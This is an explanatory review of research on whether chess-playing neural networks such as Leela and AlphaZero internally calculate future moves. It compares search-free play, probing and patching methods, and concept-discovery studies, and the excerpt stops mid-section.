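# Learned look-ahead in chess-playing neural networks, and whether it extends beyond chess

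## What is look-ahead, and how does it differ from search?

A trained neural network uses learned look-ahead when it internally represents at least one future move and uses that representation to choose its present move. Researchers have studied this mainly in Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess program built around a large neural network. On each turn, hand-written code normally steps through possible continuations, running the network many times. With that code switched off, the network still plays strong chess, choosing a move from the current position in a single run from input to output (a *forward pass*).

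This is surprising because chess programs get much of their strength from examining many continuations, and nobody designed the forward pass to examine any. The network may have learned rules of thumb about what good moves look like, or it may have learned to work out some of the coming moves internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that Leela's network represents moves two turns ahead, and that in some difficult positions its choice depends on them.

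In this research, a *move* means one turn by one player, which chess players call a ply or half-move. If White moves a knight, Black captures it, and White then moves a rook, the rook move counts as the third.

### How a chess program chooses a move

A classical chess engine combines an evaluation function with a tree search. The evaluation function scores a position as it stands. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the evaluation function in the 2016 version of Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, as a weighted sum of hand-made features such as material, pawn structure, mobility and king safety. The tree search generates the legal moves, the replies to each, and so on down to some depth, and applies the evaluation function to the positions at the end. It then carries the scores back to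 the current position by the *minimax* rule, which takes the highest score when it is the engine's turn and the lowest when it is the opponent's. The resulting line of best play by both sides is the *principal variation*.

The tree of possible moves quickly becomes too large to search in full. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) gives an average of roughly 30 legal moves per position. That makes 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 lines of three moves, about 730 million lines of six and about 590 trillion of ten. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) uses a rough average of 20, which cuts the three-move figure to 8,000 but delays the growth by only a move or so. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second in the tests that Silver and colleagues ran. At that rate, checking every line would take about ten seconds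 for six moves and more than three months for ten.

So engines skip most of the tree. The standard method, alpha-beta pruning, does this without changing the result. Suppose the engine has found a move that keeps the game level. If it then finds that the opponent can answer another candidate move by winning the engine's queen for nothing, it can drop that candidate without checking the remaining replies, because the candidate is already worse than the first move. Engines also search further where captures or checks are pending, because a count of the pieces in the middle of an exchange is nearly useless. Most modern engines still work this way, as Monroe and Chalmers note, but use a small, fast neural network as the evaluation function.

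AlphaZero, the program that Silver and colleagues built at DeepMind, works differently. One large network takes in the position and gives two outputs. The *policy* is a probability for each legal move, and the *value* is an estimate of the game's result. (People speak of a policy network and a value network even where, as here, the two share nearly all their parts.) A program outside the network, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), uses both outputs to decide which lines deserve attention. Leela copies this design, and Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, set out its version step by step. For every move *a* in a position *s*, the search stores the policy's probability P, the number of visits so far N, and the average value Q of all the positions evaluated below that move. Each round starts from the current position and at every step follows the move with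 the highest

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(visits to all moves in s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q favours moves that have turned out well. The rest of the formula favours moves that have a high policy probability but few visits, and *c* sets the balance between the two. When the round reaches a new position, the network runs once on it. The policy gives probabilities for the next moves. The program passes the value (probability of winning minus probability of losing) back up the path, changing its sign at each move because one player's gain is the other's loss. Checkmates and draws get their exact score from the rules. When the budget runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

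This is far more selective than alpha-beta. AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and lost none of the 100 games in their match. Playing strength is usually reported as an Elo rating, a number calculated from game results. Elo ratings are only meaningful within the pool of players that produced them, so a rating from a tournament between programs is not directly comparable to one from Lichess, a free online chess site.

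The network learns from the search that it guides. AlphaZero plays games against itself, choosing each move by MCTS, and then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here *z* is the actual result of the game and *v* the value that the network predicted; π(a) is the share of visits that the search gave to move *a*, and p(a) the probability that the policy gave it. The policy is therefore under pressure to give, in one pass, the answer that the search reached after many. The name for this is *amortized planning*: the cost of searching falls mostly in training, and the finished network reuses the results. Note what the training signal leaves out. It contains the verdict of the search and the outcome of the game, but none of the lines that led to the verdict. Whatever the network does to arrive at the same move, nobody has shown it how.

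### One puzzle, three ways to solve it

In the running example used by Jenner and colleagues, White is to move, and the only winning move is knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. The *target square* of a move is the square on which the piece lands, so the target squares in this principal variation are g6, g6 again, and h4.

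In the usual form of this combination, the black king is in the corner on h8, another white piece covers its escape square on g8, and the capturing pawn comes from h7. The capture moves the pawn off the h-file, which opens the file to the rook. White sacrifices the knight, so anyone who stopped after two moves and counted pieces would find White a knight down with nothing in return.

A tree search solves the puzzle by generating White's legal moves and the replies to each. After the knight move, Black has only one legal reply, and White can then play the rook move, which is checkmate. Since Black's reply is forced and White can choose the rook move, minimax scores the knight move as a win. MCTS reaches the same result less systematically. If the policy gives the knight sacrifice a low probability, the search may be slow to try it, but once a visit ends in checkmate, the move's average value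 rises and further visits follow. Here, *search* means choosing a move by comparing the results of several lines, as both methods do.

Look-ahead requires less than search. The network would only have to represent the rook's later move to h4, and that representation would have to make the knight move more likely now. It would not have to consider any other line. In a post with the same title as the paper, Jenner describes an intermediate case, in which a network might follow one promising line and, on finding it bad, switch to a safe-looking alternative without examining where that leads. This would be look-ahead, but arguably not search. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela does sometimes compare lines. Jenner and colleagues don't claim this in the paper, because their puzzles have a single clearly best line, and they list comparing several lines among the things they did not test. Cruz (2025)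 later looked for alternative lines as well, in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*.

A commenter on Jenner's post proposed a third explanation, multi-move pattern recognition. On this account, the network saw many positions in training in which the king stands on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. A knight move to g6 was often right in those positions, so the network gives it a high probability. It recognises the type of position in which the combination works without working through the moves, much as an experienced player may recognise the motif at a glance.

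The three procedures give the same answer to the puzzle, a knight on g6, so the answer alone cannot distinguish them. Changing the position might. If a pawn stood on h6, between the rook's square and the king's, the rook on h4 would no longer give check. A tree search would find this when it tried the rook move, and look-ahead would find it if the network computed what the rook attacks from h4. A network with a stored pattern would get it right only if it had learned the exception in training. But an enormous number of training games includes many exceptions, and a pattern detailed enough to include "the rook can reach h4 and the file is open" already contains a good deal about the third move. The line between look-ahead and stored patterns is therefore not sharp, so researchers still dispute which description suits Leela and have looked inside the network for evidence.

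### The network that most studies examine

Most of this work concerns one version of Leela's network, T82-768x15x24h. As the name indicates, it uses 768 numbers to describe each square and has 15 layers, each with 24 attention heads. Jenner and colleagues count 109 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), about the size of the smallest GPT-2 language model, while Sandmann and colleagues give about 95 million for the same network. Leela now has stronger networks, and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines one called BT4.

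T82 is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A language model cuts text into tokens, roughly words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each. T82 keeps a list for each of the 64 squares of the board. Each list starts as a description of what is on the square, plus some facts about the whole position such as castling rights, and every layer of the network updates it. These lists are the network's internal state, or its *activations*. To see what the network stores on h4, for example, researchers can look at the 768 numbers in that square's list.

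Each layer has a feed-forward part, which processes every square separately, and attention heads, which move information between squares. Each head uses a 64 × 64 table of weights that sets how much every square draws from every other. Each table has 4,096 entries, which comes to about 1.5 million across all 360 heads in one forward pass. Attention in Leela runs in both directions, so g6 can draw on h4 and h4 on g6, whereas a word in a typical language model can draw only on the words before it.

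The policy output computes two new lists from the final state of each square, one for the square as the *source* of a move and one for the square as the *target*. A move's score is the product of the source list of the square it leaves and the target list of the square it lands on. The network discards illegal moves and turns the remaining scores into probabilities. The score of the knight move in the puzzle therefore depends directly only on the knight's current square and g6, not on h4. If the coming rook move affects the choice, information about it must have reached the knight's square or g6 earlier in the pass, and it could only have done so through attention.

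A separate output on the same body gives the value, as probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. Jenner and colleagues explain that T82's developers trained it by supervised learning (from ready-made examples) on the MCTS results of an earlier model, rather than through AlphaZero's loop of self-play. The training targets are much the same as AlphaZero's. The policy learns to predict the visit shares of a search, and the value output learns to predict how the game ended. The original network also takes in the seven preceding positions. Jenner and colleagues retrained it slightly to do without them, because they wanted to alter positions and an altered position has no history. Sandmann and colleagues mostly use the original.

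Ruoss and colleagues, who used T82 as an opponent for their own networks, instead describe it as a convolutional network with 768 filters and 15 blocks, though they add that they could find no report of its precise architecture at the time of writing. A convolutional network combines each square with its neighbours, layer after layer, and has no attention heads. But T82 must be a transformer, because Jenner and colleagues and Sandmann and colleagues ran experiments on its attention heads, and Monroe and Chalmers, who trained Leela's transformers, describe the network in Jenner's study as one of their older transformers.

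### Four ways to look inside

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to read one piece of information from the network's internal state. To test whether Leela represents the 3rd move, they train the probe on Leela's internal state for each square in thousands of puzzles, along with the correct move, and then test it on new puzzles. A capable probe might compute the move itself instead of reading it from Leela, so Jenner and colleagues also trained probes on a copy of Leela with random weights. If the probe does far better on the real network, then Leela represents the move, but this doesn't show whether Leela uses that information.

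*Activation patching* tests that. It needs two inputs, the original position and a copy with a small change, such as an extra pawn. Researchers run the network on the original but replace part of its internal state, such as the numbers for h4 after a certain layer, with the same part from the changed position. The rest of the pass runs as normal. If the probability of the right move drops sharply, the output depended on what that part held. The change has to be chosen carefully, because a position that differs in many ways would alter the state almost everywhere, and patching wouldn't show which part mattered.

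*Ablation* is a cruder method that removes one component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero, and measures how the output changes. The component can be a whole attention head or a single entry in a head's table, such as the one that carries information from h4 to g6. Zeroing a component can harm the network in ways largely unrelated to the question, so a good experiment also removes a comparable component elsewhere and checks that this does less damage.

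Studies of Leela usually measure the effect of patching and ablation in *log odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives the right move. A fall of 1.5 lowers that probability from 50% to 18%, or from 90% to 67%. Using log odds makes effects comparable whether the network began almost certain or undecided.

The *logit lens* applies the network's output layer to an intermediate layer to show which move the network would choose if the later layers added nothing. Sandmann and colleagues adapted it to Leela. In one of their puzzles, also solved by a knight sacrifice, the sacrifice is the top move after layer 6, ranks below a losing queen check in layers 9 and 10, and has a probability of 87.5% in the final output. The method is similar to a probe but needs no training, because it reuses the network's own output layer.

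Probes and the logit lens show that information is present in a network's activations. Patching and ablation show that the output depends on particular activations, but not always what those activations encode. For example, the activations on h4 may encode a coming rook move, or just that the square is empty and a rook could go there. A case for look-ahead needs both kinds of evidence about the same squares.

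Even a complete case that Leela searches would not settle whether its procedure works only for ordinary chess played to win or could also serve other rules, goals and domains. *Retargetable search* is a search procedure that holds its goal separately, so that replacing the goal redirects the whole procedure. If "give checkmate" were replaced with "lose the queen as soon as possible", the same procedure would search for good ways to lose the queen. Jenner thinks it quite unlikely that Leela contains anything like this, but did not look for it.

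## How well can a network play without running a search?

Ruoss and colleagues tested amortized planning directly. They had Stockfish score billions of chess moves, trained transformers to predict the scores, and let the networks choose moves without Stockfish's search. Their largest network reached a rating of 2895 in blitz (games of a few minutes) against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs.

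### Copying Stockfish's verdicts

The dataset, ChessBench, starts from 10 million human games on Lichess, which contain about 530 million different positions. Stockfish 16 scored every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This work produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

Stockfish gives its scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues turned them into winning chances with Lichess's standard formula:

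win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

A lead of one pawn, or 100 centipawns, gives a winning chance of 100/(1 + e^(−0.368)) = 100/1.692, or 59.1%. A lead of nine pawns, roughly a queen, gives 96.5%. The range from 0% to 100% is divided into 128 equal bins, each about 0.78 points wide, so the one-pawn lead falls in the 76th bin. The network learns to give each bin a probability, and its estimate of the winning chance is the average of the bins' values, weighted by those probabilities.

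This scale is coarse at the top. Stockfish gives no centipawn score once it finds a forced checkmate, so Ruoss and colleagues recorded all such positions as 100%. The top bin begins at 99.2%, which corresponds to a lead of about 13 pawns, so a mate in two, a mate in nine and a lead of 14 pawns all get the same label.

They trained networks on three different targets, each of which gives a way to choose a move:

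- With *action values*, the network takes in a position and one legal move, and predicts the score of that move. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the one with the highest estimate.
- With *state values*, the network takes in only a position and predicts its score. To play, the program makes each legal move in turn, runs the network on the position that results, and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off.
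- With *behavioural cloning*, the network takes in a position and predicts which move Stockfish liked best. One run gives a probability for every move, and the program plays the most probable.

The main networks, with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters, use action values. In a smaller comparison of networks trained on the same games, the action-value network scored 492 Elo above the cloning network, with the state-value network about halfway between them. But each position supplies about 30 action-value examples and only one example of each other kind. When Ruoss and colleagues trained all three networks on the same number of examples, the action-value and state-value networks were equally strong, about 250 Elo above the cloning network.

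They suspect that cloning does worse because its label records only the best move, not how good the others were. The number of runs could also matter, since the cloning network used one run per move and the other two used about 30. The comparison does not separate the two explanations.

### Results with and without search

Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament with 400 games between each pair of programs. They also gave each program 10,000 Lichess puzzles, and counted a puzzle as solved only if the whole sequence of moves was correct. The Leela network they tested was T82, which most look-ahead studies examine.

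| Program | How it chooses a move | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChessBench network, 9M parameters | one run per legal move | 2025 | 88.9% |
| ChessBench network, 136M | one run per legal move | 2259 | 94.5% |
| ChessBench network, 270M | one run per legal move | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | one run | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | one run per legal move | 1992 | 82.0% |
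| AlphaZero with MCTS | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | one run | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | one run per legal move | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with MCTS | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 s per position | 2935 | 100.0% |

The 270M network is rated 412 Elo below the Stockfish setting that produced its training scores, a gap at which the weaker side can expect about 9% of the points. Search also still helps the programs designed to use it. Running 400 simulations adds 566 Elo to Leela's policy and 693 to AlphaZero's.

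The row for Leela's policy is the most relevant to look-ahead. The policy plays as well as the 270M network, within the margin of error, using a single forward pass, so it must work out anything about later moves within that pass.

The table is a poor guide to which training method is best, because the networks also differ in size and input. AlphaZero's network is about a tenth the size of the largest ChessBench network. AlphaZero, Leela and Stockfish receive the earlier moves of the game as input, while the ChessBench networks receive little beyond the current position.

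The puzzle scores also need careful interpretation, because the network starts again from the new position after each reply by the opponent. It can therefore solve a long puzzle without having known, when it made the first move, what it would play next.

### How much search does "searchless" leave out?

Ruoss and colleagues say that their networks play without explicit search. Ordinary code goes through every legal move, collects a score for each and picks the best, but no program explores a tree of replies. Monroe and Chalmers describe choosing by value in this way as emulating a search of depth one. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, likewise count both action-value and state-value play as depth-one search. That is fair if search means comparing lines of play by their results, even when each line is only one move long.

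The state-value version gets more help from the code, which makes each move and gives the network the new position. In the action-value version, the network receives the old position and the name of a move, such as "e2e4", and has to compute what the move changes. The code doesn't try any of the opponent's replies in either version.

Even this shallow comparison seems to help. In the table, playing by value instead of policy adds 126 Elo for Leela and 215 for AlphaZero. Lc0 (2024), the team behind Leela, puts the usual advantage on puzzles at about 150 Elo. But it is a slow way to gain strength. Ruoss and colleagues measured about 4 milliseconds per move for Leela's policy network and 117 for its value network, which they ran on each legal move in turn. Leela's full search with 400 simulations took 116 milliseconds and played 440 Elo better than the value network.

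The ChessBench networks had two other kinds of outside help. One was code that checked whether a move would make a position occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw, and set the value of such a move to 50%. The networks could not check this themselves because they could not see the history of the game.

The other problem was that many moves in a completely won position fell in the top bin and so had the same label. The network might switch between winning plans and never finish the game. In one game it had a mate in three and played a move that led to a mate in five. So when the network gave each of its top five moves a win probability above 99%, and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish ranked highest. Stockfish never helped the network reach a winning position, but it did help convert some of them into wins, which may account for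 some of the rating.

### The dispute over "grandmaster level"

The rating of 2895 comes from 174 games against people, and the rating of 2299 comes from 228 games, nearly all against bots. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gap of almost 600 points. People tend to resign lost positions, so the network's trouble with finishing games matters less against them. Bots and people on Lichess seldom play each other, so their ratings may have diverged. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots exploit more reliably.

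*Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search*, a forum post, questioned the "grandmaster-level" label. To become a grandmaster, a player must reach a rating of 2500 from FIDE, the international chess federation, and the post's author guessed that Lichess ratings run 200 to 300 points higher than FIDE ratings for the same skill. The network's opponents had also chosen to challenge a bot, so they may not have been typical. DeepMind had recruited strong players to comment on the network's style but had not reported any games against them.

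One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the network had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and lost only 2 of 365 games against people ranging from beginners to grandmasters. The sceptic accepted this and updated the post.

The reply is good evidence about blitz but much weaker evidence about slow tournament chess because, as another commenter pointed out, extra thinking time helps a human opponent but not a network that does no search. For this reason, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) write "master" rather than "grandmaster" in *Beyond Search-Imitation*. They note that nobody has tested any of these networks at classical time controls. Lin and colleagues call Leela's BT4 network "grandmaster-level", but apart from online blitz, the only games against people that Miłosz and colleagues could find for this family of networks were five against a player rated 2100.

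A network's rating depends heavily on its opponents. *CHSM8* (2026) rates the three ChessBench networks by their games against Stockfish and puts them at 2403, 2584 and 2505, from smallest to largest. These ratings are 206 to 378 points higher than the ones from DeepMind's earlier tournament, and the middle network is now ahead of the largest. I think the evidence shows that a network can be strong enough to beat grandmasters at blitz without search, but not much more.

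### Stronger networks, with and without search

Leela's networks have since improved a good deal. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) puts the policy of BT4 270 Elo above that of the team's best convolutional network, with slightly fewer parameters. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of this design and its strength. Like T82, the design keeps a list of numbers for each square. It also uses the whole position to adjust how much each square draws on every other. The same attention head may follow the movements of many pieces in an early position and mainly the king's in an endgame. In small test networks, this component was worth 83 Elo over the simplest way of encoding where the squares are.

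Monroe and colleagues trained a network of 191 million parameters on games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself with search. Miłosz and colleagues treat it as the same network as BT4. Monroe and colleagues then ran a tournament like DeepMind's, fixing the 270M network at its old rating of 2299. Their network was rated 2374 when it chose moves by policy and 2466 when it chose them by value. The policy solved 93.5% of the puzzles, compared with 94.2% for the 270M network in the same test, but needed only 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move instead of 427 billion, or 56 times fewer.

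Search remained useful after the network improved. In the full Leela program, the new network added 105 to 112 Elo over an older convolutional one, depending on the time allowed, and versions of Leela with networks of this design beat Stockfish in several online tournaments. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) shows how much search can add to a weaker network. Its program rises from 1,658 Elo by policy alone to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The gains shrink as the number of searches grows, and the last tenfold increase added only 137 Elo.

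Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve BT4's single-pass play directly. They reasoned that its policy had learned to predict where a search would spend its visits, which is not quite the same as choosing the best move when no search will follow. They let the network play itself without search and adjusted it according to the results, while penalising it for abandoning moves to which the original policy had given high probability. The best version gained only about 17 Elo, some of which may be luck from picking the best of many runs.

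In a control experiment, another copy of BT4 was trained on puzzle solutions alone. It solved 96.8% of new puzzles, up from 93.9%, but its playing strength fell by 258 Elo. A network can evidently get better at puzzles while getting worse at chess, which matters because most evidence about look-ahead comes from puzzles.

### Training a network to predict the future

The networks described so far learned only to evaluate the current position or choose the current move. Ye and colleagues trained DiffuSearch to predict the next few moves as well. Its input is the current position followed by blanks for the next move, the position after it, and so on for four moves. The network fills in the blanks over 20 rounds, keeping the predictions with higher confidence and redoing the others. Information flows in both directions, so a prediction about the third move can change the prediction about the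 first. The method is a form of *diffusion*, which image generators also use. The correct answers in training came from Stockfish's best play for both sides.

With 100,000 training games, DiffuSearch reached 1995 Elo in Ye and colleagues' own tournament and solved 58.5% of the puzzles. An ordinary policy network with the same basic architecture, trained only to predict Stockfish's next move, reached 1467 and solved 20.8%. Adding MCTS to ordinary networks brought the rating to 1469, a gain of only 2 Elo, whereas MCTS adds hundreds to Leela. MCTS was a weak rival here because it depends on a good value network, and this one was poor.

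The more interesting question is where the gain came from. Ye and colleagues varied what the network had to predict, using 10,000 games, and measured how often it chose Stockfish's move:

| What the network learned to predict | Agreement with Stockfish |
| --- | --- |
| The next move only | 22.1% |
| Also future moves and positions, both random | 22.7% |
| Also random future moves, with the positions they really lead to | 39.5% |
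| Also Stockfish's future moves, with the positions they lead to | 41.3% |

Nearly all the improvement appears once the positions follow correctly from the moves, even if the moves are random. Using good moves instead adds less than two points. When the network had to predict Stockfish's future moves without the positions, it did worse than the ordinary policy, at 15.1%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning how moves change the board, and little from learning the best line of play. The predicted lines were also unreliable, and only about half of the predicted fourth moves were legal.

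With little data, an ordinary policy trained only on the next move evidently learns too little about what follows from a move, and explicit training on this helps. But DiffuSearch's advantage in choosing Stockfish's move shrinks from 19 points to 12 as the training set grows from 10,000 games to 100,000. The smallest ChessBench network, which is only slightly larger than DiffuSearch but learned action values from 10 million games, solves 88.9% of the same puzzles. With that much data, an ordinary network might learn the same things without explicit training. DiffuSearch also runs its network 20 times for each move, so its success does not show what a single forward pass can do.

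### What strength says about the method

Playing strength rules out a lookup table but does not reveal the algorithm. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in ChessBench's training data, so a network that had merely memorised positions would have failed almost all the puzzles. The 270M network solved 95.4%. (The test on ordinary positions is less clean, since 14.7% of those, mostly from openings, were also in the training data.)

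Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the networks have distilled an approximation of Stockfish's search-based algorithm, and that transformers can therefore approximate algorithms in general instead of being "mere" recognisers of statistical patterns. The results support only the narrower claim that the networks learned to predict the numbers Stockfish's algorithm produces. A network could produce similar numbers for positions it had never seen by using either look-ahead or stored patterns.

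Ruoss and colleagues did run one experiment that bears on the procedure. A network that searched internally might use successive layers to look successive moves ahead, and extra layers would then let it look further. They trained small networks with different numbers of layers but the same total number of parameters:

| Layers | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 54.7% | 51.5% |
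| 4 | 40.5% | 44.3% |
| 8 | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| 16 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| 32 | 79.5% | 61.2% |

Adding layers clearly helps at first, but the benefit levels off at around 16 layers. This pattern is consistent with a search spread across the layers, or with any other calculation that needs several steps, such as working out which squares each piece attacks, then which pieces are undefended, then which of them a fork could win. Because the total size was fixed, the deeper networks had narrower layers, which may have cancelled the benefit of depth, so the levelling-off doesn't mean that an internal search stops at 16 layers. The test used only 1,000 puzzles, too few to tell 79.5% from 81.3%, and the odd result for four layers suggests that training was uneven.

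Performance on longer combinations is just as ambiguous. Miłosz and colleagues found that BT4 solved 99.9% of mates in one, 98.8% of mates in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. (A mate in five takes nine moves, five of them by the winning side.) Part of the decline occurs because a longer mate gives the network more chances to go wrong. But if a mate in five is about as hard as any other mate in four after the right first move, the network would find that first move about 75% of the time, compared with 99% for a mate in two. Look-ahead with a limited reach would produce this decline, but so would pattern recognition, because long combinations are more varied and any particular one is rarer in training.

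Mistakes can at least rule out some ways a network might be choosing its moves. In one of its losses to a bot, the 270M network took a pawn on h3 with its bishop. White advanced a pawn to g4, cutting off the bishop's retreat, and captured the bishop with the queen on the next turn. The sequence is four moves long, counting both sides' moves. A program that examined every line to that depth and counted the pieces would have found that the bishop was lost. The network was therefore not doing the equivalent here, even though it plays well enough to beat grandmasters at blitz.

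## What does AlphaZero's network represent about a position?

AlphaZero's network was trained without human games, yet its internal state contains much of what human players look for in a position, such as material, king safety and threats. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) showed this with probes in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, two years before Jenner and colleagues looked for future moves in Leela. A few of the concepts they tested involve a possible next move. An overlapping team later extracted concepts from whole lines of play and taught some of them to grandmasters. None of this work shows the network calculating a line in a single forward pass, for reasons that explain the design of later experiments on Leela.

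### Human concepts in a self-taught network

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a rule that assigns a number to every position. The number can be 1 or 0 for whether the player to move has both bishops, a whole number for the difference in pawns, or any value for a mobility score. They took many concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8 and wrote another 116 themselves. They needed an old version because, as Sandmann and colleagues explain, Stockfish's developers made a neural network the main evaluation in 2020.

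The positions came from 100,000 human games. For each concept, McGrath and colleagues trained probes on up to 100,000 positions and tested them on 30,000 others. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so that guessing would be right half the time.

AlphaZero's network is convolutional, unlike the transformer T82. It has 20 main layers, each of which produces 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 in all. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. (For a yes-or-no concept, it then turns the sum into a probability.) Training looks for the weights *w* that minimise

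(probe's output − true value)² + λ · (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

averaged over the training positions. The second term penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero, which makes the probe *sparse*. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Such a simple probe can do little calculation of its own. Detecting that a pawn is pinned to its king, for example, requires tracing a line from the king through the pawn to an enemy piece and checking that nothing else stands in between. A weighted sum of the raw board cannot do this, so if a weighted sum of the network's activations can, the network must have done most of the calculation.

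As controls, McGrath and colleagues trained the same probes on the raw input, on a network with random weights, and on random labels. The probes trained on random labels scored zero everywhere. When a probe does better on the trained network than on both the raw input and the random network, training has made the concept easier to read but hasn't added any information, since the position already determines whether a pawn is pinned.

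### When and where the concepts appear

McGrath and colleagues saved AlphaZero's network at many points during its million training steps and trained a separate probe for every concept, layer and saved version. They call the resulting graphs what–when–where plots, and many have the same shape. In these, probe scores are low at every layer until about 32,000 steps. After that, they rise quickly through the early layers and level off after about layer 10.

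To see which concepts matter to the network's evaluation, they also tried to predict its value output from the concepts alone. When they used only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the implied worth of each piece approached its conventional value after 128,000 training steps. When they used six broader Stockfish scores, material and space had measurable weight after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility had none until after 8,000 steps, and their weights grew substantially only from about 32,000.

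The network's play improved at the same time. The version from 32,000 training steps won all 100 games against the version from 16,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, studied these games before he saw the other results. He thought the earlier version evaluated the pieces only crudely and lost material in exchanges.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an early version of the work with grandmasters, gives accuracy figures for groups of concepts. In its slightly different test, the weighted sum has to be higher for a position that has the concept than for one that lacks it, so random weights would succeed about half the time. Near the end of the network's shared layers, the success rate on new positions was 99% for which pieces are on the board, 92% for strategic themes from a standard set of puzzles, and 76% for Stockfish's concepts, some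 of which the network evidently represents only loosely.

The levelling-off at layer 10 leaves half the network unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers either select the move or compute things not on their list of concepts. Some concepts also become harder to read as AlphaZero improves. After about 100,000 training steps, for example, Stockfish's material score is harder to predict from the later layers. McGrath and colleagues also used non-negative matrix factorisation, which splits the activations into recurring patterns without labels, but they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. If the network calculates lines of play, it could do so in these later layers, which human concepts describe worst.

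### Concepts that involve the next move

Two concepts on the list refer to a move that nobody has played yet. One is whether the player to move can capture the opponent's queen. The other, a *mate threat*, is whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move. Accuracy for the mate threat rises throughout the network instead of leveling off halfway, though the paper shows this only in a plot, without stating a number. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network "arguably" encodes some one-step planning.

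Recognising checkmate in one arguably involves some look-ahead, because the network has to take account of how a move changes the board, including which lines it opens and which squares the king can still reach, as well as where the pieces stand now. But a mate threat is a move the opponent could make if given the chance, and a good player will usually prevent it. Representing the threat is therefore different from representing the next move in the best line of play.

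A one-move concept would also miss the usual form of the combination in Jenner's puzzle, because the rook's move is checkmate only after the sacrifice has drawn Black's pawn off the h-file. Before the sacrifice, neither side has a checkmate in one for a network to recognise.

McGrath and colleagues found another hint of look-ahead in the errors of a probe that predicted Stockfish's total score from layer 10. They examined the positions with the largest 0.05% of errors. In 12 of them, the probe's score favoured White more than Stockfish's did, and in all 12, White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange.

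McGrath and colleagues' explanation is that Stockfish's search plays out an exchange before relying on the evaluation function, whereas AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through one. AlphaZero's network therefore has to allow for the coming capture, which they describe as a minimal form of look-ahead.

This is a good reason for the network to learn something about captures, but 12 positions cannot show what it learned. It might represent the recapture and its result, or it might use a simpler rule that an attacked queen is worth less than a safe one. Either would produce the same errors.

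### Concepts taken from lines of play

Looking only for known human concepts cannot reveal ideas that people don't have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for concepts in the lines that AlphaZero's search preferred. They call these concepts *dynamic* because each appears over a sequence of positions, whereas a *static* concept, such as a pinned pawn, appears in a single position.

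Suppose MCTS prefers one line because it gives White's pieces more room. Positions along that line should then have more of whatever the network uses to represent room than positions at the same depth in a line that MCTS rejected. Schut and colleagues look for a list of weights *v*, one for each number in a layer, that captures this difference:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every depth t

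Here z⁺(t) is the network's internal state for the position *t* moves into the preferred line, z⁻(t) is its state for the matching position in the rejected line, and the dot means multiplying the numbers pair by pair and adding the results. Minimising the sum sets most weights to zero, which keeps the concept simple. Strictly, the method must also require some positive gap between the two sides, or a list of zeros would satisfy every condition. The problem is *convex*, meaning that a solution no small change can improve is the best overall, so standard software can find it reliably.

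Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece. They ignore pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since the choice between them may have been arbitrary. They also add rejected lines that branch off later in the preferred line. Each extra comparison rules out more sets of weights that fit by accident.

To concentrate on advanced ideas, they used positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the network, 75 Elo apart, disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the concepts in two ways:

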